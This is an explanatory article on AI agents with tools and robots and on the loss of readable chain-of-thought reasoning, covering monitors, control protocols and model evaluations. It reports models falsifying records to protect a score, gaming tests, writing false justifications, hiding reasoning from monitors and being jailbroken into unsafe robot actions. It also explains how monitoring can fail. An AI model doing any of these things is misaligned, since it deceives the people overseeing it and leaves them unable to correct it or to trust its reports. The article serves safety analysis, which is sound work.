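# AI agents with tools and robot bodies when their reasoning cannot be read

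## Agents, tools, robots and readable reasoning

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly describes agents as models with tools that act across many steps on their own. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use a tool, the model writes a command in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result as more text.

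Developers are giving AI agents more ways to act, including through robots, while less of the agents' reasoning appears as text that a person or a monitoring program can read. Some researchers think each trend makes the other more dangerous. Judging that claim requires knowing how an agent works, why its reasoning appears as text, and what an overseer can see when it does not.

### The agent loop

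In a hypothetical hospital, an agent keeps the wards stocked. It orders supplies through the purchasing software, and at night it directs a robot that delivers crates from the storeroom. The hospital scores the agent on the share of deliveries logged as on time.

At two in the morning, the agent observes in the stock database that ward 6 has four bags of saline left. It reasons that the ward, which uses a bag an hour, will run out at six, before the next stock round at seven. It acts by sending the robot to ward 6 with a crate, due at 2:30, and ordering more saline for the storeroom. As a result, the supplier's system books the order and the robot sets off. A few minutes later, the agent observes that the robot has stopped at a fire door that should have been open, and the loop starts again. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the work can continue without anyone looking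 at any of the steps.

Tool access means the permissions and interfaces that let an agent act on other systems, such as by running code, browsing, sending messages, buying things or controlling machines. The supply agent can read the stock database, place orders up to a spending limit, update the delivery log, message the ward staff and give the robot a destination. An embodied agent senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. The supply agent is embodied only in a limited sense, because it picks destinations and the robot's own software does the steering. In other robots, a single vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. An agent's range of action is everything it can affect through its tools or its body.

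A language model issues a robot command as text, just as it issues a purchase order, but the physical effects can be harder to reverse. The hospital can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, but nobody can undo a collision between a loaded crate and a patient. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an opaque agent asks for approval only after it has committed an irreversible action, it is notifying a human who can no longer control the outcome. The paper also objects to treating "human in the loop" as a safeguard that is simply present or absent. A night manager who must confirm every large order can stop a bad one, while a manager who only reads the delivery log the next morning is also in the loop but sees the order too late to stop it.

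### Why long reasoning passes through text

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes while working on a task, before it acts or answers. Researchers first got models to write this text by asking them to work step by step, which improved the answers. In late 2024, OpenAI released a model that did this by default on an internal scratchpad, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Other developers then released models that did the same.

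The scratchpad makes up for a limit in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, probably around a hundred in the largest models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and each layer does one round of computation on the output of the layer below. Information can move up the stack and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move down. A result that emerges at layer 80 can reach layer 5 only if the model writes a token at the top and reads it back in at the bottom. If each layer does one step, a problem of 1,000 steps, each building on the last, needs at least ten passes through a hundred layers, and the model must write its intermediate results as text at least nine times. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*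 that for sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there.

Models need to write out their reasoning because of their architecture. That need weakens if the architecture changes, as in looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. People can follow the text because models learn from human writing and keep using words roughly as people do, but nothing in the mathematics stops a model from giving its tokens private meanings.

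There is also reason to expect some candour in the written reasoning, because developers who train a reasoning model by trial and reward mostly reward the final result rather than the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's internal numbers, which training also shapes only indirectly.

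However, much of the reasoning that models write is unnecessary for the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to reason in text from the propensity to do so. A supply agent probably needs written working to plan a week's orders for forty products from three suppliers, but it does not need it to choose the shorter of two corridors, even if it writes a sentence about the choice. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in such optional text, but finding none is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well. Some harms also need little planning, such as a robot pushing a crate through a closing door, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect exceptions as people give AI systems more high-stakes work.

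### Where overseers can look

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence whether a system is misbehaving. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, published a report on how monitorability could decline, based on interviews with 25 experts. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "oversight surfaces": internal activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between agents. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, instead lists five sources of evidence, including training for honesty and the way a system stores memories. The four surfaces are the more convenient list for considering where an overseer can look.

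In the hospital example, the robot is still at the fire door at 2:29, but the agent logs the delivery as complete, so its on-time score stays perfect. At six, a nurse on ward 6 looks for saline and finds none.

The external actions are the log entry and the robot's movements. The entry looks like any other, but comparing it with the position record reveals a contradiction, because the robot was recorded forty metres from the ward at 2:29. Action-only monitoring, which checks what an agent does without access to its chain of thought, can detect this contradiction but cannot determine its cause. The agent may have misread a status message, or it may have made a false entry to protect its score. Taylor, summarising the AISI report on the forum LessWrong, calls this monitoring a floor for oversight, useful where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but not enough on its own.

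The agent might write in its chain of thought that the robot will be late and that closing the delivery now keeps the score up. That would establish why the delivery was closed, and because the reasoning would come before the action, a monitoring program could hold the entry back. Models do write such things. Korbak and colleagues collected examples that include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The AISI report also rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present.

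Internal activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it computes, and people cannot read them as they would a sentence. But a developer can train an activation probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate one property, such as the risk of the next action. At 2:29 a good probe might return a high score for deception, but no reason for the score. The hospital would probably have to rely on the developer for such a probe, since customers who rent a model over the internet do not normally see its activations. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods of reading a model's internals are still too immature for broad safety-critical use.

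If the hospital runs a second agent to schedule its robots, the messages between the two agents matter too. The supply agent might have asked the scheduler to skip the arrival confirmation for ward 6 that night. The request in the scheduler's records and the log entry in the supply agent's each look harmless alone, and only someone who reads both can see that the skipped confirmation made the false entry possible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents spread their planning over many contexts and handoffs, and that no single log captures the whole chain of reasoning. It also warns that monitoring the messages may push agents towards secret codes when an overseer's constraints conflict with what the agents are pursuing.

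### Four things "opaque" can mean

Opaque reasoning is computation that shapes an action but cannot be read from anything the system writes. Writers use "opaque" for several situations, which differ in their causes and in what an overseer could do about them. The false log entry could have arisen in any of these situations.

The agent may have written nothing before the command that closed the delivery. This happens with current models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, some successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls. It happens with harmless actions too, presumably far more often, because a step like closing a delivery takes no working out.

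The agent may also have written out its reasoning but omitted the real cause. Its text might discuss the need to clear overdue items from the log and never mention the score. Anthropic tested for such gaps in April 2025 by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often justified those answers with false reasons, which mislead a reader more actively than omissions do. The low percentages need careful interpretation, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some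 models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures, so a chain of thought with a gap in it may still be worth reading.

A system can also shape its text on purpose. Suppose the supply agent has information that a monitor reads its chain of thought, and writes that the robot has confirmed its arrival. This may look exactly like an honest misreading of the robot's status, and it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the system fitted it to the monitor. Researchers therefore separately measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change what its chain of thought says when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across the leading reasoning models of the time. Later models have more of it.

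The remaining possibility is that the agent reasoned in vectors, the long lists of numbers a network uses internally. Every transformer computes in vectors during a single pass. Latent reasoning extends this to many steps, so the model carries an intermediate result forward as numbers instead of writing it as a sentence. An overseer who could inspect the supply agent's internal state at 2:29 would find several thousand decimals. In the log, an agent that used latent reasoning looks the same as one that simply wrote nothing, but the amount of reasoning behind the blank can differ. A standard transformer that writes nothing can take only as many dependent steps as one pass allows. Latent reasoning removes that limit, so the agent could have worked through a long plan and left the same empty record.

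None of this implies bad intent. The software that steers the delivery robot round a trolley doesn't write down its reasons either, and nobody takes that as a sign of scheming. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) treats both controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports from the same study that being able to alter the text does not prove an intent to deceive, and that in some tests the models with more control over their text were no better at getting past monitors. When an agent's reasoning is opaque, a false entry may still be an honest mistake, but the hospital has lost one way of telling whether it was deliberate.

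The worry about losing readable reasoning took its present form in July 2025, when Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere published a position paper calling such reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They thought it fragile because developers could lose it through changes to training or architecture made for other reasons. Three of them, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them around the start of October 2026. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes Korbak, who believes he lost his job for warning that the ability to monitor agents' reasoning was being lost.

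## The argument that tools and bodies make hidden reasoning more dangerous

Language-model researchers have mostly written about the loss of readable reasoning, and robotics and policy researchers about machines that can hurt people. The claim that the two trends make each other worse joins their work into one argument, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agent may form a harmful or mistaken plan.
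2. If nobody can read the agent's reasoning, overseers are less likely to catch such a plan before it takes effect.
3. Tools and bodies increase the number, speed, size and irreversibility of the agent's effects.
4. So opacity costs more as the agent's range of action grows.

Hardly anyone disputes that agents can form bad plans, and a plan can be bad without malice. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of AI systems with bodies and the policies that cover them, lists misspecified goals, misaligned behaviour and poor understanding of a situation among the causes of robot accidents. One of its examples is a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Korbak and colleagues point to deliberate cases, in which models pretended to have goals people would approve of while pursuing others. They note that the pretence often showed in the chain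 of thought.

Korbak and colleagues also support the premise about catching plans, since they think many of the potential risks of advanced agents stem from their opacity. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a transformer's limited number of layers forces it to write down its progress on a harmful plot, a reader could catch the plot when a tenth of it is written. A model that could loop through its layers until the plot was complete would give no such chance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answers that looping a model's layers is no worse for safety than adding ordinary layers, as long as the total depth grows modestly. His claim is about how far current models have moved towards the dangerous case and doesn't dispute the premise.

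Reading a plan helps only if someone can act on it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides effective oversight of agents into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Readable reasoning mainly improves observation. If the hospital's night manager reads at 2:29 that the supply agent is about to log a false delivery, the manager still can't prevent it without a way to hold the entry back.

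In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that abilities bring risks. They arrange systems in layers. An attacker can fool a face-recognition door lock only about what it sees, but can also mislead a museum guide robot in conversation or send an autonomous car down the wrong route. A robot with arms can handle things dangerously, and one that also has memory and software tools gives attackers the most ways in, because a fault in any layer can spread to the others. Li and colleagues are mostly concerned with attackers, so their survey is better evidence of how a system can fail than of what it might plan by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with software agents, found uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage, and found that the company's programming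 agent was working on its own for longer.

Two groups of policy researchers come close to the argument's conclusion. Delaney, Guest and Araujo write in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring the chain of thought could become increasingly important as AI enters higher-stakes settings. Perlo and colleagues think that a physical body makes it more important to understand why a system acts as it does, for example when a self-driving car suddenly changes lanes.

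### The cost of opacity in invented numbers

A simple formula separates the parts of the argument:

Expected loss per day = N × q × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a day, q is the share of those actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that overseers catch in time, and L is the average loss from each harmful action they miss. The figures that follow are invented.

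Suppose the supply agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful (q = 0.00001), which makes one harmful action every 100 days. While overseers can read the agent's reasoning, they catch 90% of harmful actions (c = 0.9) and miss 0.001 a day, or one every 1,000 days. If the hospital switches to a model whose reasoning they can't read and c falls to 0.6, they miss 0.004 a day, or one every 250 days. If each miss costs £10,000, the switch raises the expected loss by £30 a day, from £10 to £40.

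Now the hospital puts the agent in charge of ten times as many actions, and the average loss from a miss also rises tenfold, to £100,000. With the same two catch rates, the expected loss is £1,000 a day when the reasoning is readable and £4,000 when it isn't. The extra loss from unreadable reasoning has risen a hundredfold, from £30 to £3,000 a day.

Opacity makes the loss four times as large in both cases, and the hundredfold increase comes entirely from the higher stakes. The two factors simply multiply, as they would with any weakened safeguard. Worn brakes, for example, do more harm on a lorry than on a bicycle because a lorry does more damage when it crashes. This justifies more care with powerful agents, but it gives no reason to worry about opacity more than about other faults.

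There is a true interaction only if the wider range of action changes c itself, and changes it by different amounts for readable and unreadable agents. If c fell equally for both, the total loss would rise but the gap between them would not change. The table adds two invented cases to the ones above.

| Situation | c, readable | c, unreadable | Daily loss, readable | Daily loss, unreadable | Cost of opacity |
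|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 0.9 | 0.6 | £10 | £40 | £30 |
| Wide range, same catch rates | 0.9 | 0.6 | £1,000 | £4,000 | £3,000 |
| Wide range, harm spread over many small steps | 0.8 | 0.3 | £2,000 | £7,000 | £5,000 |
| Wide range, harm too fast to stop | 0.4 | 0.35 | £6,000 | £6,500 | £500 |

The argument that tools and bodies make hidden reasoning more dangerous is strongest for plans made up of many small steps. An agent with more tools can spread such a plan over more systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that human oversight is difficult partly because warning signs may be scattered across a system's components or appear only in aggregate. A written plan would show the overseer how the steps connect. Without one, the overseer has to work that out from records that each look normal.

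When an agent causes harm too quickly for anyone to use its written reasoning, losing that reasoning matters less, even though the agent is more dangerous overall. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes military officers who spent as little as twenty seconds approving the output of AI targeting systems, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target. A full written explanation would have made little difference, because they had no time to read it. An automated monitor reads much faster than an officer, but it too needs some time before the action starts.

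A robot body probably makes hidden reasoning more dangerous when the harm comes from a plan, but makes little difference when it comes from clumsiness. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same movement can be safe or hazardous depending on a robot's pose, what it is touching and what that thing is made of. The paper concludes that approving an action once, in advance, cannot be enough, and adds that decisions which are each safe at the time can build up to an unsafe result. This makes actions harder to judge from outside, so a monitor that cannot read the reasoning has less to go on. But the paper also points out that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing. A robot can understand a request, reason about it sensibly and still knock someone over, and a monitor reading that reasoning would find nothing wrong. How much a body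 adds to the danger of hidden reasoning is an open question.

### Whether less readable agents misbehave less

A model that is harder to read may also be better behaved. In the hospital example, cutting q to a quarter would offset the rise in the missed share from 0.1 to 0.4. If q only halves, overseers miss twice as many harmful actions, 0.002 a day instead of 0.001.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

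A flag records only misbehaviour that a monitor noticed, so the number of flags is N × q × c. That number halves if q halves, but it also halves if q stays the same and c drops from 0.9 to 0.45. OpenAI has other evidence for a lower q, from tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope. But the news outlet Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, thought the model recognised tests too often for low rates of misbehaviour to reveal much about its alignment.

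Another reply is that L may not be fixed. Developers can train away the misbehaviour they see, so what survives may consist disproportionately of kinds they don't see, and those could be the most harmful. That would justify the fear in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post that calls a model that attempts misconduct less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". This is a possibility, not a finding about Astra. The objection is still a good one, because a large enough fall in q would outweigh a loss of readability. A developer who could demonstrate such a fall without relying on the model's own text would have a strong case.

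### Whether watching actions is enough

An agent's reasoning can do harm only through its actions, and when the agent acts through a tool, it issues a command that other software can inspect. If that inspection is good enough, c hardly falls when the reasoning can no longer be read, and the argument fails because its second premise is false.

The 25 experts whom UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling an agent's actions is enough. Control protocols are procedures for blocking a suspicious action, rolling it back afterwards, or resampling, which makes the model produce the step again. According to the institute, developers can rely on safeguards that operate while the agent is running if monitoring and control are enough, but otherwise they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is aligned.

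The optimists' best case comes from software, where Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can usefully flag suspicious actions when resampling is easy. When a harmful action takes little reasoning, the agent's written reasoning may also reveal nothing useful, in which case an agent that writes none is no harder to oversee.

On the other side, Taylor, who led the AISI report and regards action-only monitoring as a floor, personally thinks overseers can usually catch today's models when they deliberately do bad things. His two examples of how they do this are reading the chain of thought and getting the model to admit what it did. Both depend on what the model writes, so overseers' success so far doesn't show that they would do as well if they could see only the model's actions.

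Much depends on how easily overseers can tell from an action that something is wrong. It is easy with a payment to an unknown account, or a robot entering a room it has no business in. It is harder if the supply agent finds that its on-time score improves when it serves the nearest wards first, because every delivery it makes is legitimate. A manager who compares stock levels over several weeks will notice that the distant wards keep running short, but overseers might have found the trick in the agent's written reasoning on the first night. Action monitoring catches this problem too late to count toward c, which includes only what overseers catch in time.

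Physical action also rules out rollback, one of the control protocols, because a collision can't be undone the way a database change can. Blocking and resampling still work for a robot if they finish before it moves, but a robot already carrying a crate down a ramp can't always wait safely while its next action is checked. So the experts who rely on monitoring actions have a stronger case with an agent that edits files than with one that moves objects near people.

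### Tools compared with bodies

An AI can do great harm without a robot body. OpenAI classes Astra's cyber capability as Critical, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Robots are slow, few and easy to see. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole argument about tools and still think that bodies add very little danger for now.

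| | Software tools | Robot bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent can issue a stream of commands as fast as computers respond. | Motors and batteries slow the work down, but one harmful movement can be over before anyone reacts. |
| Copying | Starting another copy takes only computing power. | Somebody has to build, deliver and charge each machine, though its software copies easily. |
| Reversibility | Backups and cancellations undo many errors, but nobody can call back leaked data. | People can repair or replace objects, but not undo a death or a serious injury. |
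| Visibility | Logs can be complete, but few people look at them, and an agent with enough access might alter them. | Bystanders can see a machine and may be able to stop it, unless it is in a private home or an empty corridor at night. |

In the formula, tools mostly raise N and bodies mostly raise L. Tools are clearly faster and easier to copy than bodies, and some software harms are as permanent as physical ones, so the sceptic is right that the argument currently depends mostly on tools.

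Perlo and colleagues concede much of this. Limited batteries, on-board processing power and range of motion hold back robots but not software agents, and this gives designers time to build safer machines. They expect these limits to ease, and to ease sooner if AI systems begin to help design hardware. Ma and colleagues cite forecasts that the world robotics market will grow from about $63 billion in 2025 to nearly $170 billion in 2032. That market includes self-driving vehicles and factory automation, so its size is a poor guide to how many general-purpose robots will work near people.

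If a thousand copies of one model share a flaw, they may all make the same mistake on the same morning. A hospital that can absorb a thousand unrelated mistakes over several years might not survive a thousand at once, even though the expected loss could be the same. Robots that share a model have the same problem. Perlo and colleagues imagine a swarm that gets caught in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

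A software agent may also be able to gain access to other people's robots, which the sceptic's comparison overlooks by treating tools and bodies as alternatives. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could become targets as AI systems get better at cyberattacks. Researchers have already shown that a suitably worded request (a jailbreak) can get commercially available robots to break their safety rules, a weakness inherited from the language models inside them. An attacker could use a jailbreak to make a robot deliberately run into someone. The danger that bodies add therefore depends on how many robots are connected and poorly protected, as well as how many the agent's owner has bought.

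Perlo and colleagues also consider whether making language models safe would make robots safe too. They accept that the risks overlap considerably, but think some come from the particular use and the organisation around it. A fault during surgery can kill the patient, and whether it does depends on things that no test of the language model covers, such as the instruments, the staff and who can take over.

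### Opaque people and trusted machines

It may seem unfair to hold an AI agent to a higher standard than hospitals apply to their staff, whose thoughts nobody can read, or to pumps and lifts that the staff couldn't explain. An agent is in some ways easier to inspect than a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes that AI systems leave extensive logs, chains of thought and activations, which make their work more auditable than the same work by a person. It adds that agents can be monitored continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about government decisions, suggests that an auditing system could in theory check every AI decision, whereas reviewers of human officials check a sample.

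No employee could meet a demand for perfect readability, so the comparison with employees rules out demanding it of agents. But the chain of thought is one of the records that make an agent easier to audit, and opaque reasoning removes it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* likewise treats auditing as beneficial only if people can examine how a system reasons.

Colleagues trust a nurse without being able to read her mind, because they have a fair idea of what motivates her, she is in one place at a time, and she can lose her licence. Even so, many hospitals require a second person to check before she gives certain drugs. People trust machines because the machines have been tested and can do little. A nurse may not know how an infusion pump works, but it only delivers fluid, and the manufacturer has tested it doing that. People accept opacity in a pump because its range of action is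 so narrow, which fits the conclusion that opacity becomes more dangerous as that range grows.

It also suggests treating robots more like pumps, which is roughly what Perlo and colleagues propose. They argue that existing law suits machines with a defined place to operate. Cars mostly stay on roads, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", but future robots may go into homes, shops and schools. Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to certify AI systems with bodies before the public uses them, based on safety tests and a document describing how the developer trained the system and where it should operate. Regulators could then confine it to those places. The tests would be stricter for a driverless limousine than for a toy.

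They also want governments to settle who pays when a fully autonomous machine hurts someone, since the manufacturer, the software developer and the person who gave the last instruction could each blame the others. One model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a designated company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while the car drives itself.

Perlo and colleagues want standards to require a "black box" that stores a robot's sensor data from the minutes before an accident and, "if possible", its reasoning. European rules already point towards such recorders, though the data must be kept for a year under the Machinery Regulation and for at least six months under the AI Act. If a robot plans in text, the recorder could preserve the plan. If it instead uses a single network to turn camera images into movements, the recorder could store the network's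 internal numbers, but investigators would still have to work out what they meant.

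## How the reasoning of language-model agents becomes unreadable

An accident recorder can preserve a plan only if the agent has written one down. Language-model agents still write a great deal while they work, but the newest ones can do harder tasks without writing and have more control over what they write. GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. OpenAI acknowledged a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with its earlier models in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report published with the model on 3 September.

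The causes of such a drop are easy to confuse because they all leave an overseer with less information, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, getting a model to write more helps if it has become terse, but not if the reasons it writes differ from the real ones.

### Harder work with nothing written

A model that can reach an answer in one pass through its layers does not need to write out its reasoning. A larger or better-trained model can do reasoning in that pass that a weaker one has to put into words. Testers measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out by blocking its chain of thought and requiring an immediate answer.

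UK AISI did this to Astra with mathematics competition problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the time a person needs to solve it. A model's time horizon is the length of problem that it gets right half the time. OpenAI published the institute's figures in the system card, which gives time horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those minutes measure human effort, which is only a loose guide to the number of steps inside the model, because a model may have learned a shortcut that a student has to discover. AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score, and that AISI had little time for testing. It tested Astra only on single questions, not on long tasks with tools, and didn't test whether the model uses its new ability to get past monitors.

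A separate estimate was close to AISI's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from the team that made an earlier set of such tests called Think Fast, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set, leaving few hard enough to show its limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that horizons without a chain of thought could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra arrived more than three years early. It did much better than earlier models on tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as looking up an item in a list and using it to look up another. Transformers were expected to need a chain of thought for these tasks.

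*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) covers the leading models that AISI had tested before release since its May warning about the loss of oversight. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

An agent in ordinary use can still write out its reasoning, and OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. Oversight depends on how much the agent chooses to write when it doesn't need to. To measure this, OpenAI has the model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what it did. The question may be whether a planted hint changed the answer, whether a proof used a certain theorem, or whether a program cheats on its tests. The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

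When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most text lengths, and the gap narrowed as the text got longer. Most of the gap came from short chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra also produced empty or nearly empty ones more often. The gap was especially large at the medium reasoning setting because Astra wrote much less there than Sol did, having both less need for written reasoning and a weaker tendency to produce it.

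When the monitor could see only the actions and answers, Astra scored higher than Sol. In some tasks this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers included more about what had influenced them. In one task, where both models covertly leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid them less skillfully. When monitors could see everything, they generally still did worse on Astra than on Sol.

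If terseness is the main problem, a developer can make the reasoning somewhat more readable by having the model reason at greater length, which takes more time and computing power. The supply agent would then write a paragraph before closing each delivery, though that paragraph might not give the true reason for closing it.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

In two of OpenAI's tests, Astra did not match Sol even with longer text. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed the answers Astra tended to give, but Astra's chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. In the other, a programming test, Astra tended to describe a trick for passing impossible tests as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't take the milder wording as proof that Astra was hiding anything.

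A popular explanation for such gaps is that the model reaches its answer first and then writes a justification. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this explains the known failures, and that a monitor can rely on the chain of thought when the model needs it to reach the answer. This view is comforting because the most worrying plans are presumably hard enough to need a chain of thought.

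Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, put that view to the test. In their main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 details such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers deleted one detail at a time from the patient's description and had the model diagnose the same patient many times, up to 2,000 in each condition. They then compared how often it was right with the detail (p₁) and without it (p₀):

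R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

R is the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that the detail must have influenced. Suppose the model is right 50 times in 100 when it has the patient's sex, and 40 times when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depended on the patient's sex, so at least 20% of the explanations would give sex as a reason if they were accurate. The monitorability score is the share of explanations that give the detail as a reason, divided by R and capped at 1. If only 1% of the explanations give sex as a reason, the score is 0.05.

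Another model read the chains of thought and judged whether each detail played a part in the reasoning. A bare mention didn't count, because models often copy out all the patient's details at the start and then ignore most of them. To make sure the chain of thought was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% probability of giving the right diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

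The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model also left out the influence of sex and age. In these cases, a model had no answer before it wrote its chain of thought, so it could not have been justifying one.

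The model might still have worked out most of the diagnosis in writing, then adjusted it for the patient's sex at the end without writing that down. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, found the point after which its answer no longer changed, and inserted the detail only there. The answer moved by about 7% of the detail's full effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. So most of each detail's influence came from changing the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never cited it as a reason.

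These results are the basis for a scale of how much a model needs its chain of thought. In the table's hypothetical examples, the hospital's supply agent secretly favours one supplier.

| Level | What the model needs the text for | The supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It picks the supplier at once and writes its reasons afterwards. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It works out the quantities in writing, then adds its preference in a single unwritten step. |
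| 2 | Letting the hidden factor take effect | The preference tilts many small judgments about price and delivery, and has little effect apart from them. |
| 3 | Many steps in a row about the hidden factor itself | It has to work out at length how to favour the supplier without the hospital noticing. |

Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They expect the written reasoning to become reliable at level 3 if the sequence of steps is long enough, and they think the earlier experiments with good results were probably at that level. Monitors would then be able to catch elaborate plots but would be poor at catching bias, which may be the more common problem in a hospital.

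The evidence has limits. The tasks were harmless, and using a patient's sex in a diagnosis can be good medicine. The largest model had 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has. The method can show that a set of explanations leaves something out, but not which explanations do. A model could also get a perfect score by naming every detail as a reason each time. Even with these limits, a single well-measured exception is enough to disprove the rule that necessary reasoning is readable.

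Their hope for level 3 also assumes that nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good, that the reasoning stays legible, and that the model has no strong control over what it writes. Astra makes the last assumption doubtful.

### Text that follows instructions

To mislead a monitor, a model would have to control what it writes in its chain of thought while solving its problem. OpenAI's CoT-Control tests measure a harmless version of that skill on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from a standard benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain relevant words or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

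When OpenAI introduced the tests in March 2026, 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training that produces reasoning models. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score only slightly. These results suggested that the training that made models reason well also kept their reasoning hard to fake.

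Six months later, in September, OpenAI reported that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Longer chains are harder to control, so it matters that the models were compared at similar lengths. For the same reason, the 60.9% is not comparable with the March scores, which cover chains of all lengths. The September figures also come only from the question-and-answer part of the tests, though OpenAI found that scores on this part closely track scores on the full tests.

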